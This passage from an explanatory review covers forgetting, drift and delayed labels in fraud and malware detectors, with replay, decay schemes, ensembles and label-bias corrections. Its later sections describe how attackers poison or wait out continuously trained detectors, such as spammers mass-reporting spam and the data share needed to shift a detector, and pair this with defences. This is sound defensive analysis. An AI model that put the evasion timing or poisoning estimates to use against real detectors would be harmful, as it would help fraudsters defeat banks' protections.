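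Rahman and colleagues also tried 11 published methods for reducing forgetting, most of them from image recognition. Some penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data. Others train a second model to generate imitations of the old data. None got above 93.4% at telling malware from harmless files, and two that replay a small stored sample fell below 78%, far worse than taking no measures against forgetting. Only iCaRL clearly helped with naming malware families, reaching 62.8%. It stores real examples up to a fixed total, divided equally among the families. On a smaller Android collection with 18 families, iCaRL reached 96.2%. The fixed total may explain part of the difference, since 100 families leave fewer stored examples for each.

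Malware-specific methods that store no old samples have narrowed the gap without closing it. *MalCL* (2025), which generates artificial malware for replay, reached 54.5% on the 100 Windows families tested in *FreeMOCA* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2026). The method in *FreeMOCA* lets the network learn the new families freely, then averages its parameters layer by layer with those of the previous network, keeping more of the old values in layers that changed a lot. It reached 66.3%, compared with 88.5% for retraining on everything.

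FreeMOCA lost only 0.6 points of accuracy on old families after learning them. Since it still ended 22 points behind, most of its shortfall must come from families that it never learned well. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), which covers network attacks, describes the usual trade-off between a model too rigid to learn new attacks and one that forgets old ones. A model that hardly learns can therefore score well on a measure of forgetting alone, so an operator should report recall on new patterns alongside recall on old ones.

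### Replaying stored examples

The simplest remedy worked better than most of the specialised methods. In a second experiment on the same monthly files, Rahman and colleagues added a random share of all the old data to each month's training set:

| Share of old data replayed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.0% |
| 1% | 93.9% |
| 10% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 95.4% |
| All | 96.4% |

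Replaying 20% of the old examples halved the training effort and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. A random 20% sample gives each old example an expected weight of 0.2, whatever its age, so the weights don't decay. Replaying even 1% helped because the archive soon becomes much larger than a month of new data.

A random sample mostly contains common patterns, so *MADAR* fills its store family by family. It takes half of each family's examples from typical members and half from outliers. It finds the outliers with an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that separates unusual items in few splits. Rahman and colleagues included outliers because the larger malware families in EMBER are each spread over several separate clusters, with members sometimes closer to another family than to each other.

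The store can divide its space among families in proportion to their size, or equally. Proportional shares worked better for telling malware from harmless files and equal shares for naming families, so the table uses the better rule for each task:

| Stored examples | Malware or harmless: random store | Malware or harmless: store by family | Which family: random store | Which family: store by family |
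|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 93.1% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| 10,000 | 94.1% | 94.7% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| All data | 96.4% | 96.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

Choosing stored examples by family helps most when the store is small. For plain detection, a store of 50,000 randomly chosen files was within 0.1 points of a carefully chosen one.

Rahman and colleagues explain that giving every malware family an equal share of the store uses much of it on tiny families that add little to the detection rate. That is true of the average detection rate, but the average hides the loss of rare patterns. In a store with room for 5,000 malware files, a family with 40 of 350,000 malware samples would get about 0.6 places under proportional shares and fewer than two under equal shares among 2,899 families. Neither rule protects it, so an operator who cares about particular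 rare families has to reserve places for them.

Replay has become a standard choice outside malware detection too. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) uses it to adapt detectors of fake images to new image generators without retraining on all the earlier data. Replay requires storage and work to choose the examples, and a stored label may no longer be right. An old payment labelled genuine may look exactly like a current fraud, and if stored examples never expire, every training run will reuse the outdated label. The operator therefore has to check the stored examples from time to time, or store mainly patterns whose meaning has not changed.

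### Floors and slower decay

An operator who already trains on a weighted archive can protect old examples by changing the weight formula. The simplest change is a floor c, below which no weight can fall:

w(a) = c + (1 − c) · λ^a

The evenly spread part of RIDER's best weights is a floor of this kind. Even a low floor can account for most of the training weight, because the archive is much longer than the half-life. With three years of data, a 30-day half-life and a floor of 5%, the decaying part adds up to 42 days of full-weight data and the floor to 55, so more than half of the total weight does not depend on age.

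A floor has a large effect on current patterns. In the earlier example, 20% of two-euro streaming payments have been fraudulent for the last 30 days and none before. The detector estimates a fraud rate of 10% without a floor, 8% with a floor of 1%, and under 5% with a floor of 5%. In return, the festival-ticket scheme keeps a weight of about 1.2 examples with the lower floor and 6 with the higher one. A uniform floor works poorly for a pattern this rare, because it preserves all the outdated payments along with the 40 useful ones.

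A bank can do better by letting the weights of frauds decay more slowly than those of genuine payments. With a half-life of 365 days for frauds and 30 days for genuine payments, the ticket scheme keeps its full weight of 40. Storing every fraud takes little space because frauds are only 0.2% of payments. But the ratio of fraud weight to genuine weight becomes 12 times as large, which raises every fraud score, so the bank has to divide the fraud weights by 12 or reset the threshold.

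Using a longer half-life for frauds than for genuine payments also causes a more lasting distortion. Suppose foreign web shops had 10 frauds and 990 genuine payments a day until a year ago, when the fraud stopped but the genuine payments continued. With a 30-day half-life for both classes, the estimated fraud share for these shops is now almost zero. With a 365-day half-life for frauds, it is still about 6% before correction and about 0.5% after dividing by 12. The detector would keep raising false alarms on a scheme that has ended.

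The half-life can also differ by scheme, following the formula for h above, so that examples of large schemes fade in weeks and examples of small ones in months. This approach requires reliable scheme labels for old and new frauds. It suits stable patterns, such as the Android families airpush and smsreg, better than patterns that change abruptly.

### Forgetting only where new data arrive

Time alone doesn't make an example wrong. If nothing new has arrived about a pattern, an old example may still be the best evidence available. Directional forgetting applies this idea to recursive least squares. In one version that Lai and Bernstein describe, the algorithm replaces the usual second step by

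P⁻¹ ← P⁻¹ − (1 − λ) · P⁻¹xxᵀP⁻¹ / (xᵀP⁻¹x) + xxᵀ

The subtracted term removes old information only in the direction of the new example x. If the features don't overlap and x contains a single feature with value 1, that feature's entry in P⁻¹ becomes λ times its old value plus 1, and all other entries stay the same. With λ = 0.977 per payment, 40 ticket purchases bring the entry to 26. It is still 26 a year later, so the first purchase of the next wave moves the coefficient by 4% of the error instead of 99%.

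*SIFt-RLS* (2024) extends this to updates that contain several measurements at once, and forgets only in directions about which the current batch provides information. Lai and Bernstein also describe a method with a separate forgetting factor for each coefficient, though its inventors developed it for only two coefficients. Separate factors would let an operator set slower forgetting for features that rarely change, as Zaidi and colleagues suggest for groups of features.

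Directional forgetting has two weaknesses for fraud detection. If a scheme returns in a changed form, the model still assigns high confidence to its old coefficient and needs dozens of examples to correct it. Ordinary forgetting would have lowered that confidence, so the model could adapt faster. Directional forgetting also protects only patterns that have their own features. If genuine ticket purchases continue all year, each one adds new information in the same direction and erases some of the evidence from June.

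The method also works only for models that keep a matrix like P. An operator can imitate it in a naive Bayes detector by decaying the counts for a feature value only on days when that value occurs. Decision trees have no direct equivalent.

### Keeping old models

An operator can keep old models instead of old examples. An ensemble trains one classifier on each block of data and combines their weighted votes. *Active Weighted Aging Ensemble for Drifted Data Stream Classification* (Woźniak, Zyblewski and Ksieniewicz, 2021) lowers these weights as the classifiers age, but raises the weight of an old classifier again if its quality is above average, a step called rejuvenation. A classifier from last June can therefore regain its influence when the tickets scheme returns, while an example's weight under exponential forgetting can only fall.

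Many ensembles drop their least accurate member whenever new data arrive, so they may discard a classifier before the pattern it learned returns. A classifier specialised in June's frauds, for example, will look inaccurate in January. Woźniak and colleagues reduce this risk by also considering how much each classifier adds to the ensemble's diversity before removing it.

Zhukov and colleagues weight the trees in their forest separately for each new item. They find the 20 most similar items among the last 1,500 and weight each tree by 1/(E² + ε), where E is the tree's error on those 20 items and ε is a small constant. A tree that is wrong on 10% of them gets about 16 times the weight of one that is wrong on 40%. A tree that is accurate on only one kind of item can therefore dominate the decision for that kind. But if the last 1,500 items include no example of the returning scheme, the 20 most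 similar items belong to other patterns, and the weights don't reflect how well each tree detects that scheme.

All these schemes need labels before they restore an old model's influence, so they miss the first frauds of a new wave. A bank could avoid the wait by running a detector with a long memory next to one with a short memory and flagging a payment if either does. The two detectors would have to share the allowance for false alarms. If their false alarms don't overlap, each can flag only 0.05% of genuine payments instead of 0.1%, so each catches somewhat less fraud.

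### Recent fraud rates as features

A detector can also follow recent changes through its inputs, which lets the model itself keep a long memory. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system at Microsoft. The system groups online purchases by product name, e-mail domain, billing country, and a combination of device type, currency and the start of the product code. Every day, it calculates the share of purchases in each group that were fraudulent, both by number and by dollar amount, over the last four weeks and the last eight. It attaches these shares to each new purchase as extra features.

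Another of these features, the weight of evidence, compares how common a value is among frauds and among genuine purchases:

WoE = ln[(share of frauds with this value) / (share of genuine purchases with this value)]

If a product accounts for 10% of frauds and 0.5% of genuine purchases, its weight of evidence is ln 20, or 3.0. A value of 0 means the product is no more suspicious than average. When the four-week fraud rate rises above the eight-week rate, thieves have probably started to target the product, and when it falls below, they are moving on.

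The model then learns a rule such as "a product with a 5% recent fraud rate is risky", which stays true when thieves switch products. The extra features turn most of the real drift into virtual drift, as the type of goods did in the earlier clothing and electronics example. Last year's examples then no longer conflict with this year's, so the operator can train on a long archive and still respond to a new attack within a day of learning about it, without retraining.

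Mao and colleagues tested boosted decision trees with and without the extra features on purchases from two of Microsoft's business partners:

| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gain in frauds caught, at a false positive rate of 0.5% | 2.2% | 12.3% |
| Relative cut in false positives, at equal recall | about 20% | about 31% |
| Recall at which they measured the cut | 84.4% | 41.6% |

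The purchases were split at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so the gains don't measure how well the features handle later drift. In a separate comparison on later data, performance fell much less with the features than without them, but that comparison used a different, though similar, dataset.

A group as broad as a country hides a shift from one product to another, while a very narrow group has too few purchases for a stable rate. Mao and colleagues chose the four-week and eight-week windows from experience and left automatic selection to future work. An operator could replace each window with an exponentially weighted rate, which requires storing only two sums per value and class.

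When a fraud scheme returns, recent fraud rates can mislead the detector. Festival tickets have a low fraud rate in May, and a model that has learned to give low scores to products with low recent rates will score the first June frauds too low. It recovers once confirmed frauds raise the rate. A long-term feature, such as the highest monthly fraud rate the product has ever had, would let the model distinguish a product with little recent fraud but a bad history from one that has always been safe. Mao and colleagues also tried combining long-term and short-term models in a cascade, and report that it helped to catch new patterns without weakening detection of existing ones.

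### A decay rate for each example

The remedies described so far need an operator to choose which patterns to remember for longer. Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, train a second model to do this instead. Their method, MUSCATEL, builds on exponential weights in three steps.

The starting point is a single decay rate, tuned on data from the period just after the training data. The next step is a mixture of decay rates, in which an example of age a has the weight

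w(a) = z₁·e^(−a₁·a) + z₂·e^(−a₂·a) + … + z_K·e^(−a_K·a)

The rates a₁ to a_K are fixed, and each is twice the one before. Jain and Shenoy use 16 of them to cover a very wide range of memory lengths, and tune only the mixing weights z. Under a mixture, a payment's weight can fall quickly at first and then level off. If 90% of the initial weight has a half-life of 30 days and 10% has one of three years, a payment from a year ago keeps 8% of its weight, instead of the 0.02% it would keep with a 30-day half-life alone. Like a floor, though, the slow part can hold most of the total weight. In this example, it would hold two thirds of the total in a three-year archive.

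The last step removes this problem by giving each example its own mixture:

w(x, a) = g₁(x)·e^(−a₁·a) + … + g_K(x)·e^(−a_K·a)

Here g is a small neural network, the scorer, which takes the example x and outputs the K mixing weights. It can assign slow decay to kinds of examples that stay informative and fast decay to kinds that date quickly. Jain and Shenoy compare this to social media, where some topics are constant and others are short-lived.

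Nobody has labels for how fast an example should decay, so the scorer learns from its effect on the main model. Training alternates between fitting the main model to the weighted examples and having the scorer adjust the weights to lower the main model's loss on a validation set from the period just after the training data. In the simpler version, the scorer raises a training example's weight if a training step on that example would reduce the validation loss, and lowers the weight if the step would increase the loss. It determines this by multiplying the gradients of the training and validation losses, which point in similar directions when the examples would change the model in similar ways.

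The main test used 39 million photographs taken between 2004 and 2014. The task was to tell which of 712 regions of the world each photo came from. The training set covered about 54 months, the validation set the next six, and the test set the following 60, with no retraining in between. The table shows accuracy in each test year. RHO-Loss, the strongest competitor, picks the training examples that should most reduce the loss on held-out data:

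| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 45.9% | 45.4% | 44.1% | 42.7% | 41.0% |
| RHO-Loss | 47.2% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 44.6% | 43.3% |
| MUSCATEL | 49.1% | 48.7% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 47.2% |

In the fifth year, MUSCATEL was 6.2 points more accurate than equal weights, a relative gain of 15%. Its lead had grown because its accuracy fell by only 1.9 points from the first year to the fifth, while the accuracy of equal weights fell by 4.9.

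Jain and Shenoy then compared the steps on the same photos. Results improved from equal weights to a single decay rate, then to the mixture, and were best with the mixture for each example. The scorer also helped when its input was only the photo, without its age. It still gave older photos somewhat lower weights on average, so it had learned to detect signs of age in the images. In a separate collection of photographs of objects, it gave higher weights to modern-looking laptops and cameras. On average, the full method's weights fell more slowly with age than those of the single decay rate, but they varied widely among photos of the same age. The scorer therefore helped mainly by separating useful old photos from outdated ones.

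Each pass through the data takes 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as in ordinary training. The results hardly changed when the researchers multiplied the base of the decay rates by a half, two or four.

The gains were smaller on other data. Jain and Shenoy tested five collections that include satellite images, medical records and news headlines, and MUSCATEL had the best accuracy on later data in four of them. On American yearbook photographs it reached 82.8%, compared with 79.5% for equal weights and 83.7% for another method, LISA. On five prediction tasks, including wind speed and airline data, its error was always lower than that of a single decay rate, but its lead over the best earlier method was small.

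Another experiment compared keeping the archive with discarding it. One model was trained on the full 60 months and then frozen. Others continued to learn from three-month blocks, with no access to older photos. The frozen model started about six points ahead and kept its lead for about three and a half years. For slowly changing data, this favours occasional retraining on a long archive over constant updates on the latest data.

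None of these datasets involves fraud, malware or any other security problem, so the size of the gain for a detector is unknown. The training method also handles recurring patterns poorly. The scorer learns which old examples to keep from a validation period of a few months. If the festival-ticket scheme doesn't occur in that period, keeping last June's frauds doesn't reduce the validation loss, so the scorer doesn't learn to keep them. Rare schemes that do occur have little effect on the loss, because it is an average over all examples. An operator who tried the method on payments would need a validation period of at least a year, with extra weight on rare frauds, and would have to wait for that year's labels before training the scorer.

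## Delayed labels and attackers who react

A bank that trains its fraud detector with exponential forgetting gives the most weight to its newest labelled payments. Investigators label only the payments that the detector flags, and labels for the rest take weeks to arrive, so the newest labels describe fraud that the detector already catches.

### Which labels arrive first

According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, delayed labels make estimates lag but do not bias them if the delay is unrelated to the detector's decision and to the label. Estimates become biased when either the decision or the label affects which labels the operator sees. Both do at a bank, because investigators use the detector's score to choose what to check, and fraud labels usually arrive sooner than labels for genuine transactions, as Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024)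 point out in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*.

Suppose a bank has 400 frauds a day. Investigators find 60 of them at once by checking the detector's alerts, and all other labels arrive after 30 days. The detector therefore flagged every labelled fraud from the last 30 days. These frauds make up 4% of the total weight of labelled frauds with a 90-day half-life, 13% with a 30-day one and 74% with a 7-day one. With the 7-day half-life, the new model learns what fraud looks like mainly from the old model's alerts, which contain only 15% of the frauds.

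The genuine payments are distorted too. Suppose a shop opened three weeks ago and has received 10,000 payments, 20 of them fraudulent. Investigators checked the ten that the detector flagged and found six frauds. In the training data, 60% of this shop's payments are fraudulent instead of 0.2%, so the next model will raise false alarms about its ordinary customers.

The bank could leave out all payments from the last 30 days, which removes most of the bias, but the model then learns nothing about the latest month. It could also count an example's age from the day its label arrives. Checked frauds would then make up 15% of the fraud weight at any half-life, but a month-old payment would count as new, and the new shop would still have a fraud share of 60%.

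### Separate classifiers for quick and delayed labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one classifier on the investigators' verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then average the two fraud scores. In their main test, labels arrived after seven days. The first classifier learned from the last 15 days of verdicts, and the second from all payments made on the eight most recent days with complete labels. Both were random forests of 100 trees, and each tree was trained on every fraud and an equal number of randomly chosen genuine payments.

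These are the results on 54.8 million payments from August 2014 to May 2015, with 100 cards checked a day:

| Training data | Frauds among the top alerts | Fraudulent cards among those checked | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers, averaged | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Verdicts only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| All payments of the latest week, with labels no bank would have | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
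| Verdicts and delayed labels in one pool | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

The averaged classifiers raised more precise alerts than a model trained on the true label of every recent payment. That model learned mostly from ordinary purchases, while the verdicts cover suspicious payments, which are the hard cases at the top of the ranking. This bias toward suspicious payments makes the alerts more precise but worsens the ranking of all other payments.

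Pooling gave worse alerts because the verdicts are so few. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, an earlier paper by the same group, explains that a pooled model hardly responds to them. A shorter half-life would give the verdicts more influence but also make the model forget its delayed labels faster. With two classifiers, the bank can choose a half-life for each and decide separately how much weight to give the verdicts.

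With a label delay of 15 days and 30 days of verdicts, 38% of the cards checked under the averaged classifiers were fraudulent, compared with 24% for a model retrained daily on delayed labels alone and 23% for one never retrained. Most of the benefit of updating therefore came from the verdicts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also created ten short streams with a sudden change by joining payments from two non-consecutive months. After the change, the share of fraudulent cards fell by 7.7% for the averaged classifiers and by 12.5% for the delayed-label model.

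The researchers tried to correct the bias in the verdicts with importance weighting, which gives each example a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection. The share of frauds among the top alerts fell from 73% to 68% on the 2014–2015 payments, and from 73% to 59% on an earlier set from 2013. The payments most likely to be checked are also those most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction lowered the weight of the examples that mattered most. Part of the drop may come from the different random-forest program they had to use for the weights. The same correction worked when they selected payments over €500 at random, because the selection then didn't depend on whether a payment was fraudulent.

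The researchers tried adjusting the two classifiers' influence daily according to the previous day's precision, but this did not improve on equal influence. The best setting in hindsight averaged 0.52. They point out that a classifier with little influence on the alerts also gets few verdicts on the payments it scores as suspicious, so it has little chance to improve.

### Retraining and updating with a gap

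Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection*, discard the latest seven days of payments instead of using the verdicts. They compare two ways of keeping a neural network up to date, using about 50 million online payments from five months. One trains a new network on a sliding window of two months. The other, incremental learning, keeps training the existing network on only the data that arrived since the last update.

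| Method | Average precision | Frauds among the top 100 alerts | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 6.7% | 20.4% | – |
| New network every 30 days | 6.5% | 20.2% | 91 seconds |
| New network every day | 10.0% | 22.8% | 95 seconds |
| Incremental, every 30 days | 9.7% | 23.3% | 42 seconds |
| Incremental, every 7 days | 10.3% | 23.0% | 10 seconds |
| Incremental, every day | 10.2% | 23.2% | 0.5 seconds |

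Daily updates matched daily retraining with a small fraction of the computation. Monthly updates did much better than monthly retraining, although both used equally old data, possibly because the updated network retains some of what it learned before the two-month window. Ten networks trained to make different mistakes did best, with an average precision of 11.6%. A network that learned without labels, and so did not have to wait for them, reached only 2.6%.

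Incremental learning has no half-life, because how much the network forgets depends on how far each update moves its parameters, which nobody sets directly. Five months is too short to show whether the network would recognise a scheme that returns after a year. Lebichot and colleagues leave catastrophic forgetting to future work.

Amekoe and colleagues compared different types of model on about 6.5 million bank transfers, of which fewer than 0.1% were fraudulent. Models retrained on stored batches, such as the boosted trees of XGBoost, did better than models that learn from one example at a time, such as the adaptive random forest. This doesn't contradict the different conclusion of Lebichot and colleagues, who compared training methods for one network. Amekoe and colleagues also stress the value of keeping past payments when fraud is rare. Learning from one example at a time saves storage,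 but this matters less here because a bank has to keep payments anyway while it waits for their labels.

### When a detector learns from its own verdicts

While waiting for human labels, an operator can retrain the detector on its own labels. These worked as well as human ones for the jailbreak detector of Piet and colleagues when the first model was good enough. Retraining this way corrects a detector's scattered mistakes but reinforces its consistent ones. Suppose the detector flags 90% of the payments in a new fraud scheme. The next model is trained on similar payments, nearly all labelled as fraud, and learns to flag the remaining 10% too. If the detector flags only 10% of them, the next model learns that such payments are genuine and may miss them all.

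Exponential forgetting makes it more dangerous to train a detector on its own labels, because the human labels fade. With a 30-day half-life, human labels hold one eighth of the total weight 90 days after a bank stops collecting them, and the detector's own labels hold the rest. The bank can prevent this by letting human labels decay more slowly. *ADAPT* (2025), which updates malware detectors on their own labels, does not directly address forgetting and describes defence against deliberately planted examples as an open challenge.

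A bank can reinforce a detector's mistakes without using the detector's labels. If neither the detector nor the cardholder notices a fraudster's two-euro test payment, the bank presumes it genuine after a month and trains on it as such. Missing labels also distort evaluation. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), the number of confirmed fraudsters stopped rising at the date of the last recorded case, while the detector kept flagging accounts. Later detections look like false alarms when compared with those records.

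### Checking payments at random

Random checks show the bank what its detector misses. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that old labels alone can't guarantee the current error rate of automatic decisions. Any set of past records is consistent with every current decision being right and with every one being wrong. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how fast fraud can change.

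In Deng's method, the bank checks a random share of the payments that it would approve or block automatically, and waits for their labels. It then calculates an upper limit on the error rate, to account for estimation noise, and adds an allowance for lag, which is the assumed speed of change multiplied by the average age of the labels. It automates the decision only if the sum is below its tolerance. For example, if 600 random checks of approved payments find no fraud, the bank can be 95% confident that the fraud rate was below 0.5%. If it assumes that the rate can rise by 0.01 percentage points a day and the labels are 30 days old on average, the allowance is 0.3 percentage points and the sum is 0.8%.

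Deng simulated such checks on three public datasets of financial transactions. With no allowance for drift, the method automated 84%, 67% and 81% of decisions. Analysts still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of transactions, including the random checks. Too few checks delayed automation, and too many eventually added more work than they saved.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider such checks unrealistic because investigators would ignore requests to look at payments that are probably genuine. On average, only 0.4 of every 200 random payments are fraudulent, so 200 checks a day find about 12 frauds a month. The bank can find more by checking payments with medium scores more often than those with low scores. It can then correct for this uneven sampling by weighting each checked payment by the inverse of its chance of selection, which is sound because the bank sets these chances itself and none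 of them is zero.

### Drift as a response to the detector

The formulas for the best half-life treat the speed of drift as given, but some drift is a reaction to the detector. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and revise them until no scanner flags them. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes underground services that sell this kind of testing.

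If a bank shortens its detector's half-life, it may catch a new scheme after two weeks instead of two months. The gang then has a reason to change its method sooner, so the bank faces more new schemes a year. A shorter half-life can still reduce fraud losses, because each scheme earns less before it ends. But a test on past data will probably exaggerate the benefit, because the data record how fraudsters responded to the detector in use at the time and can't show how they would react to the one under test.

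Attackers also benefit from the delay between a decision and its label. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this delay the blind period, and notes that fraudsters adapt their methods while still making their payments look legitimate. Banks add to the delay by testing each new model before they use it.

An attacker can also wait until the detector has forgotten an old method. With a 30-day half-life, 40 frauds from one scheme together weigh as much as a single new example after 160 days. With a 90-day half-life, this takes 479 days. An attacker who knows that the half-life is fixed, and how long it is, can estimate when an old method may work again, which is a reason for the bank to keep it confidential.

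### How much influence recent data give an opponent

Some attackers try to change what the detector learns. Bursztein reports that spammers made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Banks are exposed too, because payments that nobody disputes are labelled as genuine in the training data.

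When daily volume is steady, the latest day holds a share 1 − λ of the total weight, which is 9.4% at a 7-day half-life and 0.8% at 90 days. If that day's volume is ten times normal, the shares rise to 51% and 7%. A short half-life therefore gives a one-day flood of data much more influence.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an opponent can shift a simple detector that keeps learning as it runs. The detector flags any item that lies further than a fixed radius from the average of past items, and learns only from items inside the radius. The opponent knows how it works and can add items, but can't change existing ones. These are the largest possible shifts of the average, measured in radii, after the opponent has added i items:

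| Memory | Opponent's share of new data | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, starting from n items | All | ln(1 + i/n) |
| Exponential forgetting with λ = 1 − 1/n per item | All | i/n |
| Exponential forgetting with λ = 1 − 1/n per item | A fixed share v | v/(1 − v) on average, however large i is |

An attacker who supplies all the new data needs about 19n items to shift an equally weighted average by three radii, but only 3n with exponential forgetting. Equal weights are safer because each new item moves the average less as data accumulates, which also makes the average slow to follow real changes.

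The last row is the most useful for a defender. Each of the opponent's items pushes the average outwards by at most 1/n of a radius, and each harmless item pulls it back by 1/n of the current shift. If the opponent supplies a share v of the items, the two balance at a shift of v/(1 − v) radii, which is 0.05 for a share of 5% and 0.25 for a share of 20%. This limit doesn't depend on the memory length n. The opponent covers half the distance to it in about one half-life, so a shorter half-life lets them reach it sooner and also makes the average fluctuate more around it.

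The limit assumes that harmless behaviour stays the same and that the detector accepts all harmless items. As the average shifts, however, some harmless items fall outside the radius and no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the operator restore an earlier model and stop the updates if the false positive rate passes a set level. With an attacker's share of 5% and a maximum false positive rate of 0.5%, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

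Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack. The attacker would have needed to control between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. For one type, the theory gave a minimum of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. Kloft and Laskov consider such shares very hard to reach on a busy site.

These percentages don't apply to other models. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Kloft and Laskov's detector averages over all the traffic, but a fraud model may judge a small shop by a few dozen payments. An attacker could supply most of those while contributing very few of the payments the model sees overall.

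### Defences

A cap on the weight given to any one source or day directly limits an attacker's share of the total. Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses supply a large part of the training data, and suggests giving less weight to each further report from the same user. A bank can apply similar limits to cards, devices and shops. It can also cap each day's total weight at, say, twice the normal level. With a 7-day half-life, the day with ten times the normal volume would then hold 17% of the weight instead of 51%. The daily cap slows the response to a real surge in fraud, so the bank should apply it separately to frauds and genuine payments, and let investigators lift it once they have confirmed a surge. A cap per source is weaker against attackers who spread their activity over many accounts, and Bursztein notes that such limits have created a market in fake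 accounts.

Review before retraining gives the operator a chance to stop a bad update. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably. For a bank that already waits 30 days for most labels, one more day matters little. Bursztein recommends running the new model alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how much its decisions change, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed, hand-checked collection of attacks and normal items. The bank can include in that collection the frauds it reserves for measuring recall on old schemes.

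Running a slow model beside the fast one helps to catch returning schemes and also makes sudden manipulation harder. With a 365-day half-life, the latest day holds 0.2% of the weight, so a flood of data that misleads the 7-day model hardly affects the slow one. This protection requires that either model can raise an alert alone. Averaging the scores, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues do, would let a misled fast model pull a suspicious payment's score below the threshold. Payments that only the slow model flags are worth checking first, because they may come from a returning scheme or from an attempt to retrain the detector.

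By Kloft and Laskov's formula, an attacker who keeps supplying a constant share of the data eventually shifts both models equally far. The 7-day model shifts half that far in about a week and the 365-day model in about a year. The slower model therefore gives the bank time to notice, but only reducing the attacker's share of the data lowers the limit on how far the models can shift.
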